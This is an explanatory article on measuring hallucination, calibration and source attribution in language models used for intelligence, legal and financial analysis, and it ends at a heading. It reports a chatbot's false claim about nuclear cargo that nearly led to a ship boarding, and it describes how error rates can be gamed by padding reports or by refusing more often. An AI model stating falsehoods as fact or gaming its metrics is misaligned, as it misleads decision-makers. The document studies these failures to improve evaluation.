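# Measuring hallucination, calibration and source attribution in language models used for analysis

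## The three measures and why analysis needs them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to a request. Analysts in intelligence, law and finance use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. A hallucination is a claim that the model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the documents it was given. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own, usually a sentence or part of one. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Attribution is the linking of a claim to the source that should support it. Evaluators can measure each of these, and they need all three because a model can do well on two and badly on the third.

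### The ship report of spring 2026

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report included a statement from a chatbot that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and forces began preparing to intercept the ship.

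Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst in Special Operations Command queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. Officials checked the underlying intelligence only shortly before the operation, found the error and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

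All of this rests on CNN's unnamed sources, four of whom knew of the episode. According to the extracts from CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Nobody has published the name of the chatbot or the analyst's prompt. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model invented the nuclear link, misread an intercept, or accurately repeated an incorrect source, and each of these faults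 would need a different fix.

Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked the two men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed. The senators relied on press reports and carefully described the ship incident as a "potential AI-hallucination". The material they released does not independently establish either failure.

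In late October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, then sent President Trump a letter about the use of AI chatbots. They cited the ship as a near-miss and requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November, according to *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). No inspector general appears to have published a finding by early December 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly. Any investigator will want the prompt and the chatbot's reply. The National Archives tells agencies to keep such material when they rely on it for decisions, but Wilkinson notes that each agency decides for itself when a use is no longer just a personal convenience and must be kept as a federal record.

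Finding out whether a given model makes analysis better or worse requires measurement, because this episode does not show how often such errors occur or whether analysts with chatbots do worse than analysts without them. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but the published accounts do not say how many reports were wrong or how many were right. Military intelligence also loses information in older ways. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators looking into a February 2026 missile strike on an Iranian school found that a note from a human analyst had gone unnoticed and that the relevant systems did not communicate.

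### What each measure checks

A report on fertiliser supply might contain this invented sentence: "The Norvik plant stopped making ammonia in March (port authority bulletin, 2 April; confidence 80 per cent)." The sentence contains a claim, a citation and a probability. An evaluator can check the claim by finding out whether the plant stopped, and the citation by reading the bulletin. The probability is harder to check because no single outcome can prove 80 per cent right or wrong. She has to collect, say, 100 claims that the model marked 80 per cent and count the true ones. If about 80 are true, the model is calibrated at that level.

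Now suppose the plant ran throughout March and the port authority made a mistake. The claim is false, but the citation is accurate because the bulletin does contain the claim. The confidence can also be well calibrated. If 80 of the 100 claims are true, this one is among the 20 errors expected at that level of confidence.

Or suppose the plant did stop, the bulletin records it, and 99 of the 100 claims marked 80 per cent turn out to be true. The claim and the citation are both good, but the stated confidence is 19 points too low. A reader who takes 80 per cent as a reason to gather more evidence will spend weeks confirming what the model already had right. Overconfidence is usually more dangerous. If a model states 95 per cent confidence in claims that are true 80 times in 100, its reader gets four times as many false claims as he would expect.

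The citation can also fail on its own. In this case, the plant did stop and 80 of the 100 claims are true, but the bulletin is about berth closures and doesn't mention ammonia. The model may have learned the fact from its training text or guessed correctly. Either way, a reader who follows the citation cannot tell this true claim from a false one.

Hallucination and calibration are arithmetically related. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every claim 80 per cent confidence is wrong on 20 claims in every 100. Good calibration helps readers judge how much to discount the model's claims, but it doesn't make those claims more accurate. It may not help readers find the errors either, since identical confidence scores don't show which 20 claims are wrong. Evaluators call the ability to separate correct claims from incorrect ones discrimination, and they score it separately.

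In the ship case, the public record covers only the claim, which officials judged false. It is unknown whether the chatbot attached a probability or cited a particular intercept or web page. The operation stopped because, while the boarding party was already getting ready, people went back to the underlying intelligence and compared it with the report, which was in effect a check on attribution.

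### How a model produces a claim

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability it assigns to a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

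Each term is the probability of a token given everything before it. To use invented figures, after "The ship was carrying" a model might give "grain" a probability of 30 per cent and "centrifuge" well under 1 per cent. If the earlier text is full of sanctions, procurement networks and enrichment, the probability of "centrifuge" rises, whether or not there is one on board. Developers train models further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automated graders prefer. This makes true statements a good deal more likely, but the procedure still has no built-in step for comparing the sentence with the world.

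A model generates its stated confidence and its citations by the same procedure as the rest of its text. When it writes "80 per cent", that number is distinct from the token probabilities in the formula, which concern the words that come next. A true statement can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the statement is true. Training can bring the written number close to the real share of correct answers, but an evaluator has to count correct answers to find out whether it has done so for a particular model and kind of question. A model without access to documents can likewise cite a bulletin that never existed, with a plausible title, date and issuing office.

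Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system turns the user's question into a search, finds passages in a collection of documents, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This gives the model access to material that was never in its training text, such as last week's cables or a client's contracts, and gives the reader sources to check. It also introduces new kinds of error. The search may miss the one document that matters, or return an old version, which resembles what the senators described in the Minab case. The model may misread a passage, merge two passages about different ships, or fill a gap from memory without indicating that it has done so. The Special Operations chatbot reportedly draws on open and classified material together, which looks like retrieval of some kind, though nobody has described the system publicly. Because the failures differ, evaluators run a closed-book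 test, in which the model answers from memory, separately from a grounded test, in which it must answer from documents it is given or finds itself.

### Why errors cost more in analysis

An analytic product is a written assessment that an analyst prepares for a decision-maker. Examples include intelligence reports, legal memoranda on the odds of winning a case, and credit notes on borrowers. The analyst draws on several sources, judges what is happening or will happen, and tells the reader how sure she is and on what grounds. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysis in American intelligence, requires analysts to state both their confidence and their grounds.

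Readers of such a product usually can't see the evidence. They may lack the clearance or the time, and the product exists to spare them that work. So they rely on signs, such as the format, that somebody competent has done it for them. Schuler observes that the familiar layout of the ship report apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Before language models, the right headings and tone were weak evidence that a trained person had spent hours on a document, but a chatbot can now produce both in seconds.

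Analysts also get poor feedback. A programmer who accepts bad code from a model often finds out when the program fails, but an analyst who accepts a false claim may never find out. If a bank refuses a loan because a credit note predicts default, nobody will learn whether the borrower would have repaid it. If commanders had decided to leave the Chinese ship alone, the nuclear claim might have stayed on file, with no reason for anyone to reopen it. This makes the hallucination rate and calibration harder to measure, because both depend on knowing what was true, and the cases where the truth comes out may not resemble the rest.

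Meanwhile, other analysts copy the claim into later reports, often without the hedges, and a reader who sees it in five places may count five confirmations when there is only one source. Coverage of the ship incident gives a small example of how details change in retelling. In CNN's account, as extracted on Slashdot, officials looked into a report that a special operations analyst had put together and found the AI error. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which appeared within a day, a special operations analyst found the error.

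Some sources also intend to deceive. Unlike most chatbot users, an intelligence analyst has to assume that an adversary may have planted false information for the model to find. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, argues that for reasons like this, intelligence work differs from ordinary use in more than its stakes. The thesis describes a system that monitors posts on X without supervision and uses them to analyse geopolitical events in real time. The system showed weaknesses in handling adversarial content and in producing analysis. One student project can't establish how well the best systems would perform, but the measurement problem is general, because a model that accurately reports and correctly cites a planted falsehood will pass a citation check even though the claim is false.

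The last reason is the size of the worst outcome. Suppose an agency circulates 2,000 AI-assisted reports a month and 0.5 per cent of them, or ten reports, contain a serious false claim. If reviewers catch nine of the ten, which may well be generous given how often people miss such errors, one gets through each month, or twelve a year. Most of the twelve will do little harm, but one may lead a commander to send aircraft toward a ship belonging to a nuclear-armed state, and no number of good summaries makes up for that. Commanders most need to know how often the model is wrong on claims that could set off an irreversible action, and an average over all reports hides this.

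### How far use has gone

The volume in that example is hypothetical, but expanding the use of AI in analysis is official policy. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* describes a speech that Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, gave on 9 April 2026. He said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards, while analysts continue to do the thinking. He also predicts that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

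It is uncertain how much humans contributed to that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, which goes further than the remarks in Defense One. Neither account gives the report's subject, readers or accuracy, all of which would matter to an evaluator.

The Pentagon is moving at least as fast. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at every classification level, according to a memo seen by CNN and quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Officials defend the speed by saying that the United States must not be a step behind China in a war. That argument has some force, but it depends on the faster analysis being right often enough to act on. Checking has not kept up. Schuler, again drawing on CNN, reports that military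 and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the models' output. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.

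## Defining an error and sampling the cases

There is no common standard for verifying a model's output, so each organisation has to write its own rule for what counts as an error. Researchers have published several such rules, and the same sentence can be correct under one and a hallucination under another.

### Contradicted, unsupported or false

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement over the word "hallucination" to the tasks researchers were working on. Machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models were answering from memory, there was often no source document, and many researchers began to call any fluent but false statement a hallucination.

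In the paper's opening example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a question about where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who grades summaries would mark this answer as an error because it contradicts the passage, but someone who grades general knowledge would mark it correct.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines hallucination by comparing a model's output with its input and training text, not with the outside world. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers 2021, in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris held the Games in summer 2024, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. In another example, a document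 places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the document places them, and the model answers Paris. That is where the Games took place, but the answer counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Their distinction helps in choosing a fix, since newer documents can correct a model's outdated information but won't help if the model ignores them. It is harder to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a model's training text contained. HalluLens draws its questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most developers train on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation. If an analyst gives a minister the wrong Olympics, the answer is wrong regardless of what the training text contained.

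Papers even use the same label for different things. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms, defines a "factual hallucination" as content that is correct but missing from the source. In *HalluScore*, a set of Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) use the phrase for content that contradicts verifiable facts, so a vendor who promises fewer factual hallucinations could mean either.

An evaluator can get round most of this by labelling each claim twice, once against the supplied documents and once against the world.

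| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The documents support it** | Correct | The source was mistaken or planted, and the model repeated it |
| **The documents don't mention it** | The model added a fact from memory | The model invented it |
| **The documents contradict it** | The model overrode a mistaken source | The model misread or ignored a sound source |

Broadly defined as any false or unsupported claim, hallucination covers every cell except the one marked correct. That is the right definition for deciding what a reviewer should check, but a single total doesn't show which kind of error the model makes. A planted falsehood is much worse than a true claim from memory, which the reader can't trace but which may do little harm in a background paragraph.

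A test needs a rule, set in advance, for judging answers when the supplied text contradicts known facts. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model writes 1998, which is the correct year but not the one in the text. Liu and colleagues call this rule a conflict policy and want every test to state it. A summary of an intercepted call should follow the intercept, even if the speaker was lying. In an assessment, the model should give both versions and the source of each.

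Some claims have no known truth value. Liu and colleagues give these a third label, "unknown", and count only false claims as hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model invents a population of two million for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and they label the figure unknown. That is too lenient for analysis, where an invented figure is a defect whether or not anyone can refute it. An evaluator can record such a figure as an error under the documents label, and can publish a range for the truth label. If 30 claims in 1,000 are false and another 40 are unknown, the share of false claims lies between 3 and 7 per cent.

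### Omissions, inferences, names and dates

A report can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the file on the Norvik ammonia plant, from the invented fertiliser report, also includes a satellite analyst's note that the plant was giving off steam in April. The model writes that the plant stopped in March, cites the port authority bulletin correctly and leaves out the note. A grader who checks the claims one by one finds nothing wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts the omission of crucial details as a conflict with the source, but many tests mark only what the model wrote, so they miss omissions.

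To catch omissions, a specialist has to read the file before the model runs and list the facts that a competent report would mention, especially those that count against the likely conclusion. If specialists list 200 such facts across 50 files and the model's reports leave out 24, the omission rate is 12 per cent. This rate can't be added to the rate of false claims because the two have different denominators. Specialists will disagree about what belongs on the list, so two of them should write separate lists and settle the differences before they see any output.

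Models can also present an inference as reporting. For example, the bulletin may record that gas deliveries to the plant fell by half, and the model writes that the managers are closing it. That may be true, but no source reported it, and a reader will give the sentence more weight than a guess deserves. ICD 203 requires analysts to keep information and judgment apart for this reason. Grading can also blur this distinction. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so whoever breaks a report into claims has to keep the hedges and record whether each conclusion came from a source or from the model.

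Wrong names and dates are easy to miss because the rest of the sentence is often right. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked dozens of models for a biography of himself and checked the answers against what he knew. Some models put his doctorate in 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and others moved it from Rennes to Bordeaux or Lille. One credited him with a program called AstOrGen, when the one he wrote is Astor. A grader reading for the gist might pass all of these. In a sanctions check, a similarly small mistake could identify the wrong company. Graders should also note the date to which each claim applies, because a claim such as "commands the brigade" may have been true only in the year the source was written.

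### What to divide by

Suppose a model writes 50 reports of 20 claims each, or 1,000 claims, and declines 20 other requests. Graders find 30 false claims, which fall in 15 of the reports. If the graders made no mistakes, which needs a separate test, the same results give three error rates.

| Rate | Calculation | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% | Comparing models on similar tasks; planning how many corrections reviewers will make |
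| Share of reports | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% | Deciding whether reports can go out unchecked |
| Share of requests | 15 ÷ 70 = 21% | Estimating how many of an office's requests will end in a faulty report |

A vendor can honestly advertise an error rate of 3 per cent by counting false sentences, while a customer who counts reports containing at least one false sentence complains of 30 per cent. The customer's figure is more useful to most readers of analysis, because a commander acts on a whole report. The formal definition in Liu and colleagues' paper leads to the same figure, since an output counts as hallucinated if even one of its claims is false.

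Each rate has a weakness that a developer could exploit, perhaps unintentionally. Adding ten safe statements to every report, such as that Iran borders the Persian Gulf, cuts the claim rate from 3 to 2 per cent without removing an error. The request rate falls when the model declines more often. It would be 10 per cent with 100 refusals instead of 20, so the number of refusals has to appear beside it. Some published rates leave correct answers out of the denominator, which here would give 15 out of 35, or 43 per cent.

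A bare count of errors is worse than any of these. Monperrus ranked models by the number of false statements each made in one biography, but the longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest. The longest contained at least ten errors and the shortest none, and length alone may explain some of that difference. Another model replied that no widely recognised person had that name, so its response contained no biographical facts to check. Length matters even when the test asks for a short answer. Alansari and Luqman keep a separate record of responses that answer the question correctly and then add fabricated facts, which a grader who checked only the main answer would miss.

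These rates all count a misspelt port name the same as a false report of a nuclear cargo. An office could give errors a weight of 1 if they change nothing important, 10 if they change one of the report's judgments, and 100 if they could set off an irreversible action. If the 30 false claims include 24 of the first kind, 5 of the second and 1 of the third, the model scores 24 + 50 + 100 = 174. A second model that makes 60 errors in 1,000 claims, all of them minor, scores 60. It makes twice as many errors as the first model, but its weighted score is about a third as high.

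The weights can't be determined by experiment, and they can change the ranking. With weights of 1, 5 and 10, the first model scores 59 and is just ahead. The officials accountable for the consequences should therefore choose the weights before they see results, and publish the raw counts too. For the most serious errors, a separate limit seems safer than a weight, because under the original weights a model could offset one more false report of a nuclear cargo with 100 fewer misspellings.

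### Choosing the cases

An error rate applies only to cases like those in the test, and tests of analytic work are scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in cyber investigation and in open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available information. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4 per cent under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

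The review also contrasts two ways of testing models on cyber threats. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91 per cent, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. The other test was based on analysts' actual work. Models had to sort a stream of raw material, search for context and draft a report, and none met a standard that analysts would accept on the hardest parts. Today's models would probably do better on both tests, but an office that chose a model by its multiple-choice score would have learned little about the quality of the reports it would get.

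The best source of cases is usually a random sample from the office's log of recent requests. Many published tests deliberately use harder cases. Alansari and Luqman started with 1,500 questions, tried them on several models, kept those most likely to cause hallucinations, and then added some untested ones to reach 827. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but it will overstate the error rate in ordinary use.

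A random sample may contain too few high-stakes requests to measure their error rate. An evaluator can include extra ones, then weight each group's error rate by its share of actual requests. Suppose 90 per cent of requests are routine, with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent are high-stakes, with an error rate of 6 per cent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 per cent. Without reweighting, a test with equal numbers of each would show 3.5 per cent.

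Some cases should have no answer in the file. Bang and colleagues ask models about things that don't exist. In one of their examples, a model describes Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookstore, as known for its unique collections of novels. For a grounded test, the evaluator can take a real question, remove the one document that answers it and see whether the model abstains. She should also run the question with the document in place, because otherwise a model that always declines would get full marks.

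Evaluators seem to test planted documents least, even though such documents matter most in intelligence. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated agentic systems, which choose their own tools and searches, only under benign conditions. An evaluator could put a forged port bulletin among ten genuine documents, two of which contradict it, and check whether the model's report mentions the conflict. Running the same file without the forgery shows how much the forgery changed the report. If nothing in the file contradicts the bulletin, neither a model nor a person could detect the lie from the text alone, so a fair test is whether the report names the bulletin as its source and warns that it is the only one.

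Testing on material newer than the training data shows whether a model is answering from its documents or from its training. It also guards against leakage, which happens when test questions end up in the training text. Bang and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, a public test, had lost much of its value through leakage, and found wrong answers in its key. HalluLens reduces this risk by generating new questions for each run. An office can get much the same protection by testing on last month's cables and replacing them whenever a newer model arrives. Models with web access need extra care because they can look up the answers to a public test.

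Public tests will also miss classified and specialist work. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) used three sets of reports from intelligence training, each with a hidden plot. The largest, Atlantic Storm, has 111 reports, of which 46 are irrelevant. For two of the sets, they removed from the answer key whatever a single report stated outright, so that a model got credit only for conclusions that required combining several reports. Their results come from models that are now obsolete, but the design is worth copying. The reports are popular in courses and competitions, so newer models may have seen the solutions.

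Another problem with a sensitive test is that running it on a company's model can show the company the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a possible remedy from Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure computing. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a small Gemini model inside protected hardware on Google's cloud. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. An agency would still have to approve such hardware for secret text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also setting up a programme that keeps its test data hidden from developers,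 though it is starting with image analysis.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives general guidance for ten governments' joint work on testing. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, match the conditions of real use, and keep questions or answers private. However, it deals with ready-made tests and does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results, both of which an office with its own files has to do.

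### How much a sample can show

If a model makes no errors in 300 independent cases, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent. At a true error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

A bound of 1 per cent is weak for rare, serious errors. A model that made serious errors in 0.5 per cent of reports, as in the earlier agency example, would still make none in 300 cases about 22 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Monperrus lists 13 models with no errors in their biographies and concludes that zero hallucination is achievable. If one of those biographies contained 20 independent claims, the upper bound on that model's error rate would be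 14 per cent.

Claims in the same report are rarely independent. If a model confuses two ships in the opening paragraph, half of what follows may be wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. The correlation is 0 if errors occur together no more often than by chance, and 1 if every report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With 20 claims per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,000 claims carry as much information as 1,000 ÷ 4.8, or about 208, independent ones.

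Whether a correlation of 0.2 is realistic depends on how the errors are spread across reports. If each of the 15 faulty reports contained two false claims, the correlation would be only about 0.02. If one report contained 11 and the other 14 had one or two each, it would be about 0.19.

If the 1,000 claims are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 3 per cent error rate is 2.1 to 4.3 per cent by Wilson's method, which suits rates near zero. With 208 effective claims, the interval is 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. An evaluator who needs the error rate to be below 5 per cent could be confident that it is from the first interval, but not from the second. The report-level rate is even less precise, since 15 faulty reports out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of 19 to 44 per cent.

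If errors within a report have a correlation of 0.2, the report gives no more information than five independent claims, however many it contains. Graders who can check 1,000 claims would therefore learn more from ten claims in each of 100 reports, equivalent to about 357 independent claims, than from 20 in each of 50. The same correction applies when a sample contains no errors. If 300 claims from 15 reports are all correct, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Evaluators have to take the correlation from an earlier test because they can't estimate it from a sample without errors.

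In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, which gives guidance on evaluation statistics. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An office choosing a model for next month's requests needs the wider measure. Its confidence intervals are larger because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not across the wider population. NIST's companion guide on running such tests, AI 800-2, appears to still be a draft, on which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026.

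The AI 800-3 guidance also shows how to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, using a regression technique called a generalised linear mixed model. This technique gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. In one comparison, a group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were valid, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at each penguin question than at each logic question. This matters to an analytic office because running a request on the same file several times may expose a false claim that appears in only some of the answers, but will make one that appears every time look better established.

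## Scoring answers given from memory

When a file doesn't contain the answer, a model may answer from memory. An office therefore needs to measure, with a closed-book test, how often those answers are correct and how often the model responds "I don't know" instead.

### How the test works

The evaluator writes short questions, each with only one correct answer. If the answer can change over time, the question includes a date, as in "Who commanded the brigade on 1 March 2025?" She turns off search and other tools, tells the model that it may decline to answer, and asks each question in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. A grader compares each reply with the key and marks it correct, wrong or abstained, which means the model declined or said it didn't know.

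SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, made this format popular. It has 4,326 questions. Its developers suggested giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis adopted that idea for AA-Omniscience, which it launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, business and health. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated agent drew the questions from authoritative publications and rewrote or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard, so the test overstates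 the error rate in ordinary use.

Before each question, the model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades the reply as correct, partially correct if it is nearly right, wrong, or an abstention. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain, that counts as an abstention.

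### What the scores mean

Artificial Analysis publishes three main figures for each model. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers, then:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. It failed to give a correct answer to 61 per cent of the questions and gave a wrong one to 81 per cent of those, or 49 per cent of the whole test. xAI's Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64 per cent, so it was wrong on 39 per cent of all questions. The two models would tie in a ranking by accuracy, although GPT-5 gave wrong answers to an extra tenth of the questions.

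Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, which is a reason to publish accuracy next to the net score. General ability was a poor guide to the results. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, did better than several newer models that beat it on most other tests. The leading models in the six subject areas came from three companies, so a law firm should look at the law results before the overall ranking.

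In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two more recent models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. Their scores show how much the choice of penalty matters. The last three rows of this table follow from the first two.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| **Wrong answers as a share of all questions** | 22.0% | 23.8% |
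| **Correct minus wrong** | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| **Correct minus three times wrong** | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions. The shares of all questions it answered correctly and incorrectly were each 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, Fable 5 is better than Fable 5.1, but having no answers would be slightly better than using either.

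Anthropic's newest model does much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, the best on the board. The difference means that it got about 12 per cent of all questions wrong, so its hallucination rate is still around 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. LFM3-1.7B is too small to have stored many facts, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most questions.

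Whether Fable 5.2 is the best choice therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it scores 79 − 36 = 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would beat that score if its accuracy were above about 49 per cent. With a penalty of one point, that model would need an accuracy above about 68 per cent to beat Fable 5.2.

The Fable scores also come from more than one model, because Anthropic's service passes any request flagged by its safety filter to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8 per cent of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions. An office that uses different settings may get different results.

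### Why a model's rate changes between versions

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55 per cent for Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026. By September the rate was 63.6 per cent for what was apparently the same model. Artificial Analysis had replaced the model that grades the answers between those dates, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

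At launch, Fable 5 had a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55 per cent, which means it got about 61 per cent of the questions right and 21 per cent wrong. In September it got 65 per cent right and 22 per cent wrong. The hallucination rate rose mainly because its denominator, the share of answers that were not correct, fell from 39 to 35 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the new grader accepted some answers that the old one had marked as partially correct, though a change in how Anthropic rerouted requests could also have contributed.

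So a model's hallucination rate can go up because it has given more correct answers. This can even lower the model's score on the company's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on this test has a weight of 10 per cent and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100 per cent, has a weight of 5 per cent. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to one in every hundred questions, all of which it had previously declined, it would gain 0.10 points on the index for accuracy and lose 0.11 for its hallucination rate. An office can avoid this problem by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions.

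Claude 4.1 Opus shows a bigger discrepancy. It led the original ranking with an accuracy of 36 per cent and a net score of 4.8, which imply a hallucination rate of about 49 per cent. A later board from Artificial Analysis lists the rate as 0 per cent for both this model and Claude 4 Opus, while the next-lowest model is at 25 per cent. Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have explained the zeros, and missing data seems more likely than a perfect record. A buyer can detect a false zero by subtracting the net score from the accuracy, which gives the share of wrong answers.

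The October 2026 revision of the test makes old and new scores hard to compare. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, then added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the revised set, so comparing Fable 5.2's higher score on it with Fable 5.1's 43 on the old set probably understates the improvement. The company has published some of the new questions too. When it launched the revision, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. If future models do noticeably better on the public questions, the most likely explanation will be that those questions leaked into their training data.

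### Why models guess

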